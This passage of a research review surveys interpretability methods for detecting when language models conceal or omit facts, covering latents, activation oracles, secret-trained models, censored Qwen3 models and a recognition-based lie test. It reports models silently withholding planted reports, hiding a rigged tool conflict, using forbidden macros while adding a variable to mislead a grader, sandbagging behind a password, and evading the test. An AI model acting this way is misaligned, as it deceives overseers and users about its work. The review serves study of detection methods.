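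Anthropic concluded that the model had correctly recognised the reports as planted, which may be why it left them out, and that it represented the omission as a form of concealment. The first conclusion makes the omission look more like a judgement that the reports were untrustworthy. The second fits the wording of the answer, which presented old knowledge as if it came from the search.

The reports were missing only from the model's output. They were in its input, latents responded to them, and a separate latent seems to have represented withholding them. A positive-only dictionary can therefore include latents for both the reports and the withholding. The omission was also easy to find in this case because the auditor had written the reports.

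The researchers then monitored the same latents on a random sample of transcripts from reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good responses. The pattern appeared in some of them, although Anthropic gives no rate. In one transcript, the model ignored a planted instruction to write in capital letters and didn't mention it.

The researchers also had the model continue the transcript in a voice other than the assistant's. Of 30 continuations written as outside analyses, 12 raised the possibility that the answer was uncooperative or deceptive. Results were less consistent for a second omission, in which the model had seen two versions of a file, one harmless and one with instructions for escaping its sandbox, and had told the user only about the harmless one. None of the analyses raised a problem with this, but 5 of 10 simulated user messages did. All 10 did when the researchers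 began the message with "Why are you", but that opening makes a complaint likely.

Anthropic reports no steering or ablation of the latents for either omission, so the "holding back" latent may have contributed to the model's silence about the reports or only been active at the same time. A direct test would be reducing the latent's activation and checking whether the model then mentioned the reports.

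Anthropic attributed the two incidents to training that teaches the model to ignore suspicious tool results, and saw no evidence of broader concealment. Developers often want a model to ignore a prompt injection without comment, but Anthropic considered it undesirable that the model seemed to represent doing so as hiding something from the user.

### Can a latent labelled "deception" be trusted?

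The interpretation of the Opus 4.5 case depends on the latents' labels, which should be read with caution because an active deception latent doesn't show that the model is deceiving anyone. In the same model, a latent for fraud and deception was often active when someone asked it to play a human character, including in a harmless exercise for call centre staff. The model may have been checking whether the role-play was deceptive, but Anthropic could not rule out that it represented the role-play as deceptive.

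Deception latents can also stay inactive when a model lies. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and Chawla (2025) tested 38 models in a setting where lying helped them reach a goal, and models from every family lied. In dictionaries for Llama and Gemma models, latents automatically labeled as related to deception rarely activated during the lies. Steering with more than 100 of these latents failed to prevent lying.

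In another test, about insider trading, the overall pattern of unlabelled latents did separate deceptive answers from compliant ones. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their results preliminary, and this one is based on heatmaps and two-dimensional plots. The separation in such plots might reflect a difference in topic or tone rather than deception.

Anthropic's researchers started from a suspicious transcript and read the labels of the latents active on it. DeLeeuw and colleagues instead chose latents by their labels and checked whether they responded to lies. A monitor watching for unknown deception would have to use the second method, which failed. Both tests by DeLeeuw and colleagues also concern lying or breaking rules. Even a latent that responded to every lie could miss an omission, as a truth probe could.

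### Unmentioned tool results and rewards

A similar problem appeared in the next version of the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a case study on misrepresented tool results. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) analyses an example. The user asked for a calculation with the answer 491 and told the model to use a code tool. Researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report tool results accurately.

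A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The first turns an activation $h$ into a written description $z$, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{h}(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. The rebuilt activations captured 60–80% of the variance. The description can mention anything, whereas a dictionary is limited to the latents it has learned. But training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, and many contain false claims about the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore put more trust in general themes, and in claims that recur at several positions, than in details.

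On the rigged calculation, the descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported part of this account. The model had worked out an answer ending in 91 while reading the question, and this influenced the output more than the tool's 92 did. That explains why the model answered 491, but not why it didn't mention the conflict.

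The same method revealed a more troubling case in a training transcript from Claude Mythos Preview. The task forbade macros (shortcuts that generate code), but the model used one and added a variable declaring that it hadn't. According to the descriptions, the model was thinking about how a grader would see its work and added the variable to mislead that grader. The model's own text contained none of this reasoning.

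A toy experiment included the kind of intervention that the Opus 4.5 case lacked. The user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description of one activation, changing "reward" to "penalty". They converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. This made odd answers more common, and steering with a random vector had less effect. The model therefore represented the reward it didn't mention, and that representation influenced its answers.

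### Models trained to keep a secret

In the Claude cases, nobody could check the readings against a known secret. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) made that possible in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* by training models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One kind of model hints at a secret word but never says it. Another follows an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing it. The third gives advice suited to a man or a woman but claims not to know the user's gender.

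A smaller language model acted as the auditor. It knew what kind of secret to look for, read one exchange and the output of one method, and then guessed. The internal methods were:

- Logit lens, which lists the words that a middle-layer activation would predict if it were the final one.
- Token similarity, which lists the words whose own vectors are closest to the activation.
- A sparse autoencoder, which gave the auditor either written descriptions of the most informative latents or the words closest to their directions.
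- Noise, which the researchers added to the activations in the hope of disrupting the concealment.

The external methods changed only the text or how the model sampled its replies. In the most successful ones, researchers wrote the start of the assistant's reply ("My secret is:") or the start of the user's next message ("Yes, it's:") and let the model continue.

The table shows the auditor's success when the prompt was a direct request for the secret. The figures for the word and the gender are percentages of correct guesses, and random guessing would get the gender right half the time. The figure for the hidden instruction is a similarity score out of 100 for the best of five guesses.

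| Information given to the auditor | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply only | 1 | 13 | 50 |
| Logit lens | 4 | 21 | 66 |
| Token similarity | 3 | 52 | 58 |
| Autoencoder, descriptions | 1 | 26 | 87 |
| Autoencoder, words | 3 | 42 | 61 |
| Noise in the activations | 1 | 17 | 57 |
| More random sampling | 2 | 23 | 60 |
| Many examples of revealed secrets | 2 | 18 | 56 |
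| Started reply | 4 | 96 | 95 |
| Started reply plus noise | 5 | 92 | 95 |
| Started user message | 7 | 97 | 98 |

The results for the secret word depend heavily on the prompt. When the prompt asked for a hint, the logit lens raised the auditor's success from 42% to 84%, and two of the other internal methods did equally well. The auditor did worse than with the hint alone when these methods were run on the original model, which had no secret, so the useful information came from the secret. When the prompt asked for the word itself, success fell to 4% or less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that the model needs the word to write a hint, but doesn't need to recall the word to refuse to reveal it.

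Omissions are hard to detect when a model has learned to avoid a whole subject. The model may never activate the omitted fact, and then its activations look much like those of a model that doesn't have the fact.

The external methods also failed to recover the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed the English word itself. Asking for it in another language worked better. The internal methods had looked far more effective in an earlier version of the experiment, because the training data consisted almost entirely of examples about the secret, which left traces of it throughout the model's activations. Mixing in ten times as much ordinary conversation removed this artefact.

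### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about the activations of another model, usually a close relative. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert each activation $v$ from the suspect model at a placeholder in the oracle's prompt. If $h$ is the oracle's own activation there, the new one is

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

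so the inserted activation always has the same length as the one already there. The researcher can then simply ask what the secret word is. The oracle had practised on about a million examples, such as questions about system prompts and guesses at nearby words, but never on a model with a secret.

Given activations from Cywiński and colleagues' direct questions, the oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method. On the hidden instruction it scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal method and 97% for the external method of starting the user's message. On the other two kinds of secret, it matched or beat the best external method. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle often guesses, because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty.

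Repeating the question helps identify which answers are guesses. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked for the secret word ten times and accepted an answer only if at least eight responses agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3% among accepted answers, but only 19.4% of cases produced one. The method is therefore useful for confirming a suspicion, but the lack of an accepted answer gives little indication of whether there is a secret.

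Bauer and colleagues also retrained the oracle on better questions and on activations from several layers. Its score on their benchmark, where 0 is chance, rose from 0.244 to 0.435. Its answers were less vague but still frequently included made-up claims.

An oracle can also give the right answer without reading it from the activations. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *current activation oracles are hard to use*, asked an oracle what a censored Qwen3 model was withholding about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The oracle was a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3, so it already contained the facts. It sometimes revealed more with no activations inserted than with them, apparently because training it as an oracle had weakened its censorship.

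In their most relevant test, they gave Qwen3 maths problems that were either complete or missing a necessary measurement. They collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that could appear in its reasoning either way, and gave the oracle the activations on those phrases. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same answer whether or not the problem was complete. It never named the missing measurement, and it reported that something was missing in 59% of the complete problems. The oracle gave no sign of being able to notice an absence, although the activations on such short phrases may not have contained the answer, and the test did not involve deliberate concealment.

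### Facts that censored models leave out

Chinese developers train their models to avoid politically sensitive subjects, so researchers don't have to train these models to omit facts. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions about such subjects. To find out what was missing, they extracted more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model's answers and had a rater model mark each fact as mentioned, left out or contradicted.

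Someone who reads only a model's answer has no list of facts to check it against. When asked how policies in Xinjiang have affected Uyghur culture, one model wrote about the government's commitment to protecting it and the traditional festivals that people can celebrate. The answer seems complete, and a reader who didn't already know about the restrictions on the Uyghur language would have no reason to look for them.

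The models had learned many of the facts they left out. Across ten answers per question, the smaller model correctly mentioned 26% of the facts. After fine-tuning on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, it mentioned 73%. The fine-tuning examples contained none of the facts, so the model must have learned them earlier. However, starting the user's next message, which had worked well on two of the artificial secrets, made the answers to these questions less honest. Methods that work on artificial secrets therefore may not work on ordinary censorship.

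To detect the bad answers, Casademunt and colleagues showed each model its own answers as if another model had written them, and asked whether they were accurate. This worked almost as well as asking an uncensored model. A linear probe did nearly as well in the smaller model but worse in the larger one. They had trained the probe on the same sentences following either an instruction to be accurate or an instruction to be inaccurate. The probe couldn't rely on wording, so it might in principle respond to a misleading omission as well as to a false statement.

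The results don't show whether the detector catches omissions. An answer counted as untruthful if its overall honesty score was 50 or less out of 100 and it mentioned no more than half of the facts, regardless of how many it contradicted. This groups answers that only leave facts out with answers that say something false, so a detector could score well by catching mostly false answers.

Sparse autoencoders were less helpful. A few latents seemed to add information about the omitted facts, but most just responded to particular words in the text.

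### Hiding a fact or not having it

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, tries to separate concealment from ignorance by adapting a police technique. An investigator shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. For a language model, the details are the options in a multiple-choice question. Using questions that the model answers correctly, Dingeto computes a recognition direction:

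$$w = \text{mean}(x_{\text{correct}} - \bar{x}_{\text{wrong}})$$

Here $x_{\text{correct}}$ is the activation at the end of the correct option and $\bar{x}_{\text{wrong}}$ is the average over the wrong ones. On a new question, each option's projection onto $w$ is its recognition score. The warning sign is a large gap between the highest score and the score of the option the model chose. If the scores are 3, 0.5, 0 and −1 and the model chooses the second option, the gap is 2.5, which suggests that the model represents the first option as correct and is withholding it. If all the scores are close to zero, the gap is small and the model probably hasn't learned the answer.

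When prompts told eight models to hide what they knew, the highest-scoring answer was correct 70–87% of the time, compared with 28–40% on questions the models didn't know and 25% by chance. The scores also identified 93% of the answers concealed by a model that other researchers had trained to perform badly unless given a password. After a procedure meant to erase hazardous knowledge from Gemma 2 9B, the rate fell from 85% to 39%, about the same as for questions the model had never been able to answer.

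It is harder to tell whether a model that gives a particular wrong answer is concealing the right one. The AUROC was 0.72 for a model that Dingeto trained to hide answers and 0.89 for the password-locked model, compared with 0.65 and 0.85 for methods that used only the models' outputs. A model trained to evade the test did so completely while keeping most of its ability to answer.

These experiments involve wrong answers. To use the test on an omission, an auditor would have to include the omitted fact in the list of options, and an auditor who can do that already has a good idea of what is missing. For free-form questions, Dingeto instead collected options from the model's own answers, including some it gave when it wasn't hiding anything. The auditor then doesn't have to guess the missing fact, but this only works for facts the model will state under some conditions.

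A low recognition score can mean that training erased the fact or that the model never had it, and Dingeto acknowledges that the test can't distinguish the two. Suppose a model recommends a medicine without mentioning a dangerous side effect that doctors discovered after the model's training ended. The network contains neither the fact nor any sign of withholding it, so writing the start of the model's reply, questioning an oracle and inspecting latents would all fail to reveal the omission. Someone would find it only by checking the answer against a more recent source.
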